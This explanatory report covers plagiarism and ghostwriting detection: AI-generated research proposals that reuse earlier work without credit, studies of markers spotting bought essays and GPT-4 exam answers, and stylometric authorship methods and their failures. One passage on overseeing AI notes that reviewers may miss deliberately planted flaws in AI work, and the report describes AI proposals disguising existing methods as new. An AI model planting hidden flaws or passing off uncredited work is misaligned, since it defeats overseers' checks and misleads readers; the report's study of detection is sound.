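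Word matching alone did surprisingly well. A standard search method that gives more weight to rare words listed 58% of the sources among its first ten suggestions, compared with 45% for the embedding method that had done best in 2025. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this is because technical terms tend to survive even heavy paraphrasing.

These results are probably better than a checker could expect in practice. The organisers had AI models pick 200 generated papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, whereas a plagiarist would prefer papers without such traces. Every paper in the test was also plagiarised, so the test couldn't measure false positives. A program that always returns ten suggestions will also return ten for an original paper, and someone has to read them.

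In a second set of 543 papers, the organisers gave a model three sources at once and did no such selection. The best program tested on this set put 80% of the sources in its first ten suggestions, but this set had more papers on which every program did badly. The organisers suspected that the model had invented much of those papers, and couldn't say whether enough of the sources remained for them to count as plagiarism.

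### When only the idea is borrowed

Someone can copy a research idea without copying any of its wording. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for this kind of copying in AI-generated research. In an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts had judged AI-written research proposals to be more novel than proposals written by people, but nobody had asked them to look for plagiarism.

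Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 researchers in natural language processing to do that. They used Si and colleagues' method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate five proposals on each of 12 topics that matched the researchers' expertise. The researchers chose three proposals per topic, 36 in all. Another 14 documents had already appeared as showcase examples of AI research: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers from a system called The AI Scientist.

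The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, because none of the documents credited the sources. They then emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores according to the replies.

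The experts claimed plagiarism in 18 documents, or 36% of the total. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the total, of which seven scored 5 and five scored 4. Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 showcase examples. One of these five proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with what it called a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' reviewers hadn't noticed that the same method had appeared in a 2023 paper as a "weighted adjacency matrix", or that the rest of the proposal matched that paper step by step.

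The generated proposals had already passed an automated plagiarism check. A language model searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for similar papers, compared each proposal with the ten most relevant and discarded it if any was too close. The check removed only about 1% of proposals. When Gupta and Pruthi ran the confirmed cases through Turnitin, it didn't identify the source of any. OpenScholar, an AI search tool covering 45 million papers, suggested the right source for one.

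To find out where automated checking fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers, then tested two language models on those versions under three conditions.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% caught | 89.0% caught |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% caught | 68.5% caught |
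| The proposal alone | 1.3% caught | 32.7% caught |

Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi tested them on. The two language models date from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models, and the differences between the rows matter more. Both models usually recognised the copying when given the source, and most of their failures came from not finding the source. All 480 proposals were plagiarised, so the experiment can't show how often the models would flag an original one as plagiarised.

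### What the instruction to look for sources changed

The experts had instructions to suspect that each proposal was "some rephrased version of existing research" and to find the original. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated novelty instead. A reviewer can stop once an idea seems new, and a reworded idea seems new to any reader who doesn't remember the source. The experts had to keep looking for that source. A novelty score is also only an opinion, whereas the search produces a particular earlier paper that other people can check.

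An instruction like this can also cause false accusations. The experts knew that Gupta and Pruthi expected to find plagiarism, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. The 24% is more credible than the 36% because source authors confirmed it, though researchers may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's work. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources, so the true rate could be higher than either figure.

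The experiment also doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do, because the experts didn't examine human-written proposals under the same instruction. Plenty of human research also resembles earlier work that its authors never cited. A close match doesn't establish intent either. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work as new, but a model that had learned the method in training and described it in different words could produce the same proposal.

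## Can markers recognise work that a student bought?

When a student buys a newly written essay, text-matching software has no source to find. All five websites in *Contract cheating in UK higher education* (Medway, Roper and Gillooly, 2018) promised work free of plagiarism, and one backed the promise with a £5,000 guarantee. The researchers bought two undergraduate essays on branding from different sites. Turnitin matched 24% of one and 14% of the other, but no single source accounted for more than 3% of either. Neither score would have raised concern at the researchers' own universities, so detection would have depended on the marker.

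### Markers who weren't looking

For a study published in 2016, the historian Lisa Lines ordered an undergraduate and a master's history essay from each of 13 companies, as she describes in Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*. Three academics marked all 26, believing that students had written them and that the exercise was a check on consistent grading. Based on their average marks, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and seven of the 13 master's essays passed. Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016) reported that one at each level earned a high distinction. Turnitin found copying in three of the 26 essays. According to Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), the markers didn't suspect that any of the essays had been bought.

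Over half the essays used a different referencing system from the one Lines had asked for. In some, the writer had used a thesaurus to swap words until the sentences made no sense, or had left unfilled prompts for the student's details on the title page. Lines thinks a professor with 200 papers to grade in three days would attribute these clues to carelessness.

Medway and colleagues sent their two essays to ten academics who taught brand management at different universities. The markers knew they were helping with research, but not what it was about. The essays averaged 60.3 and 59.5 out of 100, but marks ranged from 40 to 75 for one essay and from 50 to 85 for the other. When markers disagree this much about the same essay, a marker can't conclude much from an essay that seems somewhat better than expected.

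Dawson and Sutherland-Smith treat both results as a detection rate of 0%, which is a little unfair to the markers. In their marking guide, Medway and colleagues asked for a mark and each essay's strongest and weakest aspects, and Lines had given her markers an innocent explanation, so a marker with a passing doubt had little reason to write it down. The two studies are good evidence that bought work can pass, but weaker evidence that markers can't recognise it.

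A better test used real exams, with AI in place of the hired writer. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up accounts for 33 fictitious students at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They used these accounts to submit 63 pieces of work by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, to take-home psychology exams, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. They removed stray reference lists but otherwise left GPT-4's wording unchanged.

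These markers had a normal procedure for reporting misconduct. The department's guidance told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered mostly material from outside the course, or cited sources that didn't fit the claims. Nearly all the markers knew that AI threatened the exams. Yet they flagged only four of the 63 AI submissions, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a degree class higher than the students' own. So general awareness, written guidance and a way to report suspicions were not enough to make markers examine each script for signs of cheating.

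### Markers who were looking

In a pilot study, *Can markers detect contract cheating?* (2018), Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith of Deakin University in Australia gave seven experienced markers the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of them bought. They told the markers that some of the work was bought and asked them to find it. The markers caught 62% of the bought assignments and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. With so few markers and assignments, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

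A television test seemed to contradict this. *Good Morning America* gave four former admissions officers five application essays, one of which the programme had bought, and none of the officers identified it. Dawson disputes the programme's conclusion in *Don't believe Good Morning America*, a post on the blog of his research centre, CRADLE, because his own studies had far more markers and assignments. The television result is weak evidence in any case, because four people each picking an essay at random would all miss the bought one 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

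Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's larger study had 15 markers from courses in psychology, nutrition, marketing and genetics. Each marker judged 20 assignments, attended a three-hour workshop and then judged 20 new ones. Every set of 20 contained 14 assignments from student volunteers and six that the researchers had bought from websites, which they gave the same instructions and marking criteria that students received. The markers caught 58% of the bought work before the workshop and 82% after it. They wrongly flagged 17% of genuine assignments before the workshop and 13% after it, but that difference could be due to chance.

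For the workshop, the researchers chose the four assignments from each course that had misled the most markers, including at least one bought and one genuine. They didn't tell the markers why they had chosen these. The markers for each course sat together and spent 20 minutes on each assignment, debating whether a student had written it. Once they had decided, a facilitator told them whether it was bought, and they revised their notes on the signs of bought work. They spent the last hour combining these notes into a shared list, which the researchers emailed to them before the second round.

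In ordinary marking, a marker who passes a bought essay rarely finds out that it was bought. The workshop gave markers that feedback on the cases where their instincts had been worst.

The study had no control group, so the workshop may not explain all of the improvement. The markers might have improved just from practising on the first 20 assignments, and the second set of bought work might have been easier to spot. The 600 decisions also came from only 15 markers and covered only 48 different bought assignments, 24 in each round. The two markers in marketing went from catching a third of the bought work to catching all of it, which accounts for about eight of the study's 22 extra catches. Without those two markers, detection still rose from roughly 62% to 79%.

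### How often a flag was right

In the larger study, 59% of the markers' flags were correct before the workshop and 73% were correct after it. These figures depend on the share of bought work, which the researchers set at 30% to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. The share in a real course is probably much lower. The table applies the formula from the first section to the same error rates, assuming that 4% of the work is bought.

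| Markers | Bought work caught | Genuine work flagged | Flags that are right if 30% is bought | Flags that are right if 4% is bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, no training | 62% | 4% | 87% | 39% |
| Larger study, before the workshop | 58% | 17% | 59% | 12% |
| Larger study, after the workshop | 82% | 13% | 73% | 21% |

If the trained markers read 1,000 assignments, 40 of them bought, they would catch about 33 and wrongly suspect about 125 honest students. The untrained markers in the pilot would catch only 25 but wrongly suspect fewer than 40 honest students. When cheating is rare, the reliability of a flag depends more on a low false-positive rate than on a high detection rate, and the workshop mainly improved detection.

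The false-positive rate is also the less stable of the two figures. Both studies included second-year psychology, where untrained markers wrongly flagged 4% of genuine assignments in the pilot and 21% in the larger study. A university that relied on the pilot would badly underestimate how many innocent students its markers might suspect.

Nobody knows what share of assignments are bought. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite a review of surveys since 2014 in which about 15.7% of students admitted to paying for work. That is a share of students rather than of assignments, and most of those students presumably wrote much of their work themselves. In another survey they cite, two-thirds of 916 Australian academics had suspected contract cheating at least once, but there was no way to tell from the survey whether the academics were right or how much they had missed. The experiments have a milder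 form of this problem, because the researchers had to assume that the student volunteers had written their own assignments.

AI has probably changed the figures too. TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide from Australia's university regulator, describes generative AI as having largely displaced "homework help" services. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, estimated that 22% of UK undergraduates had cheated with AI in the 2023/24 academic year. To let students answer without giving themselves away, he asked one group how many of six harmless statements were true of them, and gave another group the same list plus a statement about cheating with AI. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who cheated. If a large share of submitted work is now partly AI-written, a marker who suspects that a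 student didn't write something will be right more often than the 4% column suggests. This assumes that markers notice AI writing as readily as bought writing, which the Reading experiment gives little reason to believe.

Flagging an assignment in these experiments also had no consequences. The markers only had to give a verdict, whereas a real accusation needs evidence that will persuade a disciplinary panel. TEQSA tells universities to treat such signals as reasons to investigate, not as proof, and considers academics' opinions of the text fairly weak evidence compared with records of how the student worked.

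### Authorship or poor fit?

The markers may have noticed unfamiliarity with the course rather than ghostwriting. *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (Times Higher Education, 2017) reports that the most common reasons they gave in the pilot were that an assignment didn't address key questions, had a poor structure, lacked sections such as tables or figures, or contained little psychological theory. These faults suggest a writer who hadn't taken the course, but they are just as typical of an enrolled student who skipped most of it.

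TEQSA's list of warning signs helps explain why bought work has such faults. Students may send the seller only the bare details of the task, and the seller saves time by reusing old material. The result can be only vaguely relevant, cite sources from the wrong discipline and leave out the reading that everyone else on the course used. Some signs, such as sources in a language the student doesn't speak, point more directly to another author, but most are signs of hasty work by someone who never saw the lectures.

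The bought work at Deakin also seems to have been poor. Dawson describes its overall quality as very low in the CRADLE post. Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan (2019), as quoted by Coast Mountain College Library, found that 52% of the work bought from the same kind of website failed. Lines's essays did better, with 18 of 26 passing. So the Deakin markers may partly have been separating bad assignments from good ones, as they do in ordinary marking. A researcher could test this by pairing each bought assignment with a genuine one that earned the same mark and seeing whether markers could still tell them apart.

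Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish the lists of indicators from the workshop. The lists varied a good deal between subjects, and the researchers worried that sellers would use them to improve their products. If the cues are mainly about poor fit, a seller could remove many of them without the lists, by reading the assignment brief carefully and asking the student for the lecture slides.

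A more capable writer removes these cues by doing the job well, which limits what the Deakin results can predict about AI. A marker who flags an essay because it misses the question has found a real fault, even if the student wrote every word. People overseeing an AI system also want to find such faults, so this skill is useful while the system's work is visibly deficient. But having it is no reason to expect reviewers to recognise a hidden property, such as a deliberately planted flaw, in work that meets every requirement they can check.

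The benefit of telling people to look, and then telling them when they were wrong, seems more likely to carry over. Leike proposed planting flaws to test evaluators. A company could also use planted flaws to train its code reviewers, by giving them the answers afterwards. The reviewers would still learn only about flaws the company knew how to plant.

The better the hired writer, the more obvious it should be that the work is too good for the student, but only to a marker who knows what the student usually produces. At Reading the marking was anonymous, so an excellent answer from GPT-4 looked like one from an excellent student, and the guidance about work that seemed too good to be true did little to help.

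*Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) tested whether markers catch more bought work when software compares it with the student's earlier assignments. Twenty-four experienced markers from five courses each judged 20 assignments, six of them bought. They then read a report from an early version of Turnitin's Authorship Investigate and could change their minds. According to Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019), the program compared each assignment with seven earlier ones by the same student, using features such as sentence length and complexity. The share of bought work that markers caught rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives.

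This is less than half the improvement that followed the workshop, and some of it may have come from looking at the assignments a second time. Dawson argued that software is still useful because staff can't always spend three hours studying bought examples of the assignments they are about to mark. The comparison also depends on the student having written the earlier work. Thomas Lancaster, a contract-cheating researcher then at Imperial College London, told Times Higher Education that he had seen a seller advise students to hire the same writer for every assignment, so that their style would never appear to change.

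## How is an author identified from style, and when does it fail?

Software that compares an essay with a student's earlier work relies on stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. The checker uses the earlier work as the reference and doesn't have to find a source text. The classic demonstration comes from a historical authorship dispute with only two candidates.

### Two candidates and plenty of known writing

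In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published the Federalist Papers, essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but 12 could have been by either Hamilton or Madison. Both men were slow to claim their essays, probably because some of the arguments conflicted with positions they took later. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words.

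Mosteller and Wallace had about 94,000 words of Hamilton's known writing and 114,000 of Madison's. Even with that much text, crude measures such as average sentence length could not tell the two men apart, because they wrote so alike. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

Mosteller and Wallace preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Writers need these whatever the subject, and seldom notice how often they use them. Mosteller and Wallace avoided words like "war", whose frequency depends on the essay's subject. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

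Their illustration of how a word count becomes evidence uses "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word essay should then contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it, and once if Madison did. For rare events like this, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing a word exactly *x* times when the average is *m*:

probability of *x* uses = *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ˣ / *x*!

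If "also" appears four times, the formula gives a probability of 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so the count is about ten times as likely if Madison wrote the essay. A historian who began with even odds should favour Madison by about 10 to 1. One who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, but only by about 100 to 1. The same calculation for other words gives more ratios, and multiplying them combines the evidence, so no single word has to be decisive.

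The main analysis used 30 words and favoured Madison for all 12 essays. After several corrections, the odds were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, and 800 to 1 for the next weakest. Mosteller and Wallace doubted their largest odds. For one essay, the odds changed by a factor of 22,000 when they replaced the Poisson formula with one that lets an author's habits vary between essays. They also had to allow for mistakes in the calculation and for the possibility that Madison had heavily revised Hamilton's drafts. Given these uncertainties, they thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme.

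Small edits also affected the odds. The newspaper version of No. 58 had an "upon" that was missing from the book Mosteller and Wallace mainly used. Restoring it cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, though they were still around 4 million to 1 before the corrections.

A simpler analysis in the same paper shows why function words were a good choice. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted 20 words using half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second, so the first half alone would have led them to overestimate how well the method worked. More meaningful words, such as "innovation" and "destruction", lost most of their value for telling the authors apart in the second half, while the function word "upon" did slightly better.

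### Burrows's Delta

In 2002, the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a measure called Delta, which is easier to calculate and works with any number of candidates. It has three steps:

1. Choose the most common words in a collection of texts, and work out how often each one occurs in the disputed text and in each candidate's known writing.
2. For each word, subtract the collection's average rate and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies. The result is a z-score. A z-score of +1 means that the writer uses the word more than average, by one standard deviation.
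3. For each candidate, find the difference between the candidate's z-score and the disputed text's z-score on every word, ignore the sign, and take the average. This average is Delta, and the candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match.

For *n* words, the formula is:

Delta = (|*z*₁(text) − *z*₁(candidate)| + … + |*z*ₙ(text) − *z*ₙ(candidate)|) / *n*

The table works through an invented example with three words and two candidates. Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

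| | *the* | *of* | *upon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate in the collection | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Disputed text | 60 (0) | 35 (+1) | 0.75 (−0.5) |
| Candidate A | 70 (+1) | 35 (+1) | 0.5 (−1) |
| Candidate B | 55 (−0.5) | 27.5 (−0.5) | 2 (+2) |
| Difference in z-score from A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference in z-score from B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Delta is (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 for A and (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.5 for B, so A is the better match, even though the disputed text is closer to B in its use of "the". Standardising the rates keeps the most common words from dominating the result. For example, the disputed text differs from B by only 1.25 uses of "upon" per 1,000 words, but that is a large difference for such a rare word.

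Real studies use many more words. According to Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026), most measures of this kind work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words.

Some candidate will always have the lowest Delta, even if the true author isn't on the list. Burrows tested for this with 32 long poems, 16 by poets in his collection and 16 by others. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* reports that he identified the right poet for 15 of the first group, and that the scores correctly showed that 15 of the second group were by nobody in the collection.

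Wang describes an audit of a method for attributing plays from Shakespeare's time. The method's claimed success rate of 93.6% came from always accepting the closest author. When the auditor applied the method's own stricter criterion for a match, the rate fell to 72.3%. For George Chapman, who has few surviving plays, it was 30.8%.

### Deciding without a list of suspects

A teacher who suspects that a student bought an essay rarely has a list of people who might have written it, so the teacher has to judge whether the same person wrote this essay and the student's earlier ones. Researchers call this authorship verification. It is harder than choosing between Hamilton and Madison because two texts by the same person always differ somewhat, and the checker has to decide how much difference suggests another author.

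Unmasking, a method Koppel and Schler introduced in 2004, tests how deep the differences between two texts go. The checker cuts both texts into chunks and trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell which text each chunk came from. The checker then removes the features that helped the classifier most, retrains it, and repeats both steps several times.

If one person wrote both texts, a few obvious features, such as the characters' names or a switch from past to present tense, may account for most of the difference between them. Once these features are removed, a classifier's accuracy at telling the texts apart falls quickly, perhaps from 95% to 60%. Different authors tend to differ in many small habits, so the classifier can still distinguish their texts well without the most useful features.

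Unmasking originally required whole books, and a later version still needs about four printed pages. Koppel and Schler thought the method didn't depend on language, period or genre, but their evidence was a single case. Other researchers tested it on five English authors and found it was right 96% of the time when comparing prose with prose, but 77% when comparing prose with plays.

Koppel and Winter's impostors method tests whether a questioned text is closer to the suspected author's known writing than to any of a set of texts by other people, the "impostors". It repeats this comparison over many rounds, each with a different random selection of features. The score is the share of rounds in which the suspected author's writing is closest. If a new essay is closer to a student's old essays than to any impostor's text in 90 rounds out of 100, the student probably wrote it.

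This depends heavily on the choice of impostors. If the student's old and new essays are both about *Macbeth* and the impostors' essays are about photosynthesis, the student's old essay will be the closest match in every round, whoever wrote the new one. Impostors work better when their writing is hard to tell from the student's. In one Greek test that Wang reports, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 after researchers switched to impostors like these and also changed the scoring. AUC is the probability that a program rates a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

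Ghostwriter, a system from the University of Copenhagen, applies verification to Danish high school essays. Its developers trained a neural network on a large archive of students' essays to judge whether a new essay matched a student's earlier ones. In a 2019 test where half the cases had a different author, it was right about 88% of the time. If both kinds of error were equally common and 4% of essays were bought, only about 23% of its flags would be right, which is close to the figure for Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's trained markers. The test also used other students' essays as the work of different authors, so it didn't measure how well the system detects a professional essay writer.

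### How many candidates and how much text

Stylometry can also work with far more than two candidates. In a 2008 study, Abbasi and Chen identified the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time. Accounts differ on how much text this took. Wang says a few thousand words per author were enough for results like this. But Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, who built a faster version of the method, say in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) that most of Abbasi and Chen's datasets had between 23,000 and 43,000 words per author.

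In a test with 100,000 bloggers, a program using 1,188 features of writing style was given three posts by one blogger and ranked the right person first about 20% of the time. Random guessing would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. An investigator could use such a ranking to narrow down a search, but accusing the top-ranked blogger would be wrong about 80% of the time.

A program's attributions are more reliable when it can leave doubtful cases unanswered. In another study, a program choosing among 10,000 bloggers was right 46% of the time when it had to name somebody. With a filter that withheld doubtful answers, 93% of the names it gave were right, though it correctly identified 39% of the authors.

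Short texts are a bigger obstacle for schools. A 2015 study found that reliable attribution required about 5,000 words for English novels, and that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Many student essays fall between those lengths. Some frontier language models can now name an author from a single text without a list of candidates, but the methods described here need a good sample of each candidate's writing.

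### When the topic changes

All of these methods compare a questioned text with known writing, and they work best when the two are alike in everything except possibly the author. A change of topic, genre or setting can lead to one writer's texts being attributed to different people, or different writers' texts being attributed to the same person.

If Alice's known stories are all about wizards and Bob's are all about spaceships, a classifier trained on them can get a perfect score on similar stories by learning that wands mean Alice and rockets mean Bob. It will then name the wrong author when Alice writes about spaceships and Bob writes about wizards. Bischoff and colleagues ran an experiment like this in 2020 with fan fiction (stories fans write about existing characters). Wang reports that when they swapped the fictional worlds between training and testing, one classifier fell from 100%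 to 44.6% and another from 98.9% to 67.4%, even though the authors were the same people and none were trying to hide their identity.

Verification can fail just as badly. Halvani and colleagues tested 12 methods on Reddit comments whose topics didn't match. The best scored 0.533 on a measure like accuracy that gives some credit for declining to answer, so none did much better than chance. In the same study, the best method scored 0.792 on scientific papers written more than 15 years apart on average. The verification task in the 2023 PAN competition paired different kinds of language, such as written essays and spoken interviews, and one competitor reported an AUC of 0.53.

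Changing the genre can reduce accuracy more than changing the topic. In one study, 21 undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. Programs identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was missing from the training texts, but 82% when the genre was missing. A longer gap in time between texts can also make identification harder. For online reviews, one verification score fell from 0.90 when the texts were up to a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine or ten years apart.

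A teacher who compares an essay with a student's earlier work can wrongly suspect an honest student or miss a bought essay. If the earlier work is all lab reports, a personal essay the student wrote may look like someone else's writing. Shared vocabulary can hide a change of author when the earlier work covers the same subject as a bought essay.

### How a benchmark can reward the wrong skill

In some published results, the problem of changing topics looks nearly solved. PAN's authorship tasks from 2018 to 2021 used fan fiction, with test texts set in different fictional worlds from the known writing or the training data. In 2021, the best verification system reached an AUC of 0.99 on authors and fictional worlds absent from its training data.

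But a program can do well on this kind of test without looking at style. Sawatphol and colleagues built one that used only content words, the words that show what a text is about. It had an AUC of 0.96 on part of a PAN benchmark labelled "cross-topic", and still had 0.95 when they rebuilt the test to control for topic more strictly.

Texts set in different fictional worlds can still share a topic. Someone who writes courtroom romances about one set of characters may well do the same with another. PAN's organisers found that pairs of texts by the same author were more similar in topic than pairs by different authors. So a program that answers "same author" whenever two texts share a topic will often be right, and its correct answers count as much as those of a program that recognises the author.

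This doesn't prove that the best systems relied on topic, because content words also reflect style. One writer might use "attendant" where another uses "caregiver". To find out what a system has learned, researchers have to separate author from topic. Wegmann and colleagues did this with Reddit comments. Their model had an AUC of 0.79 when the pairs of comments by different authors came from anywhere on the site. The AUC fell to 0.58 when both comments in each of those pairs came from the same conversation, so that a difference in topic no longer indicated different authors.

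When researchers had a language model heavily rewrite blog posts, a program's accuracy at naming the blogger dropped by 66.5 percentage points. The same rewriting made no significant difference to accuracy on Reuters articles. The researchers attributed this to each journalist covering a fixed beat, which meant the program could still identify the author from the subject after the style had changed.

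Anyone who judges a checker by a benchmark faces the same problem, whether it checks essays or the output of an AI system. A high score shows that the checker could separate the two groups in the test, but not which difference between them it used. If that difference disappears in real use, the checker will no longer be accurate.

PAN's organisers warned in 2022 that near-perfect scores might have given the false impression that verification was nearly solved. After 2023 they replaced the classic task with detecting AI-written text. A much broader benchmark from 2026 covers ten languages and 66 genres. When models searched for a text's author, the best one placed the right author among its first five suggestions only 26% of the time. Wang considers this consistent with the 0.99, because success across fictional worlds on one website is weak evidence of success across languages and genres.

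### What reduces the problem

Function words help identify an author, but their use can also vary with topic. In a study of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, four of ten frequent function words varied with the subject. The researchers then kept only the 22 features that seemed unaffected by topic. Using these, a program could no longer tell articles about culture from articles about politics, as its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 49%. It still identified the author 93% of the time, compared with 96% before. This is encouraging, though telling two journalists apart is an easy version of the task.

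Training can also make topic useless as a clue. Liu and colleagues used parallel translations of the Bible, in which the same verses appear in different styles. A model that could rely on content during training scored 94.9% on similar material, but only 55.3% when content no longer helped, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on material where content didn't help scored about 87% on both tests.

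It also helps if the known writing covers several topics. When Sapkota and colleagues gave a program four documents per author, it did better on a new topic if the four covered several topics than if they covered one, in all 24 comparisons. So a school that wants a useful record of how a student writes should keep work from several subjects, preferably written under supervision.

### When writers disguise their style

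Hamilton and Madison wrote anonymously, but they didn't expect anyone to identify them by counting their prepositions. A writer who knows about stylometry can try to defeat it. Some may do so to commit fraud or harass someone, but a whistleblower whose employer has samples of everyone's writing also needs to disguise their style.

Brennan and colleagues tested how well people with no training in stylometry could disguise their writing style. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 45 people met their requirements. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing from school or work, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, they described their day while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. The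 whole task took about an hour.

Brennan and colleagues then used three programs to try to identify the writers, with the formal writing as a reference. The strongest program measured 557 features, including letter frequencies, punctuation and 403 function words. For each group size from 5 to 40 candidates, the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 random groups. To get a baseline, they trained the programs on most of the formal writing and tested them on the rest.

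When Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, rebuilt the strongest program and ran it on the formal writing in the original data, it picked the right writer out of 45 candidates 83% of the time. On the passages where people hid their style, it did only somewhat better than guessing, and the other two programs did no better than guessing. When the programs had samples of McCarthy's writing, they attributed up to 67% of the imitations of his style to him.

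Brennan and colleagues concluded that people could reduce stylometry to guesswork just by trying to write differently. But the experiment had no control group. The baseline came from formal writing, often from the same documents as the training text, while the disguised passages were about the writer's neighbourhood or daily life. Nobody wrote about their neighbourhood without trying to hide their style, so the programs might have done badly on the disguised passages anyway because of the change in topic and setting.

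### What the control group showed

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays they collected from new writers in 2019, and published a revised account in 2026. This time everyone described their neighbourhood, following one of three randomly assigned instructions. Twenty-one people simply wrote the essay, 27 tried to hide their style, and 17 imitated McCarthy.

With ten candidates, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The programs identified writers in the control group about 40% of the time, and people who hid their style or imitated McCarthy about 20% of the time.

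| Writing that the programs had to attribute | Candidates | Right author named |
|---|---|---|
| Formal writing from the 2012 experiment | 45 | 83% |
| New essay, no disguise | 10 | about 40% |
| New essay, disguised | 10 | about 20% |
| Random guessing | 10 | 10% |

So disguise works, but the original experiment overstated its effect. The programs did much worse on an ordinary new essay than on the formal writing, even with fewer candidates to choose from. The two rows describe different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new topic and setting lowered the programs' accuracy more than the disguise did. It also means that anonymous writers are harder to identify by stylometry than the 83% implies, even if they do nothing to disguise their style.

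The replication had only 21 writers, each of whom contributed one essay, and drawing 1,000 random groups from them doesn't make up for the small sample. Imitation was more effective than hiding one's style in the 2012 experiment, but less effective in the replication. Wang and colleagues suggest that some people may be better at disguise than others, or that McCarthy's style suits an account of someone's day better than a description of a neighbourhood.

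Machine-translating the control group's essays into another language and back into English reduced accuracy about as much as imitation did. Brennan and colleagues had found translation fairly ineffective at hiding authorship, but the software changed a great deal between the two experiments.

Results on the easier test can also be misleading. Wang compared three programs on both sets of essays. RoBERTa, a neural language model, did best on the 2012 collection, where topic could help, scoring 87%. On the replication's essays it came last with 19%, while two older programs that count words and other simple features both scored 29%.

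### Training on disguised text

People trying to identify a writer can also adapt. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, trained an identifying program on text that software had already disguised. They took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers and used two disguise programs. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, while Mutant-X makes repeated small changes and keeps those that make the author harder to identify. The table shows how often the identifying program named the right blogger after each kind of training. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

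| Posts used for training | Tested on original posts | Tested on posts disguised by DS-PAN | Tested on posts disguised by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Disguised by DS-PAN | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Disguised by Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Disguised by either | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Original and disguised by either | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

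A program that had never seen disguised posts lost between 26 and 32 percentage points. Training it on the same kind of disguise it was tested on recovered most of that loss, and nearly all of it for Mutant-X. Training on a different kind helped much less, and after training on Mutant-X the program did slightly worse on DS-PAN posts than it had with no special training.

The last row is probably the most realistic case, because the investigator doesn't know whether or how someone has disguised the text. The program was then right 61% to 69% of the time, depending on the kind of post. Preparing for disguise lowered its accuracy on undisguised posts by about ten percentage points, so an investigator who does the same will make more mistakes about honest writers.

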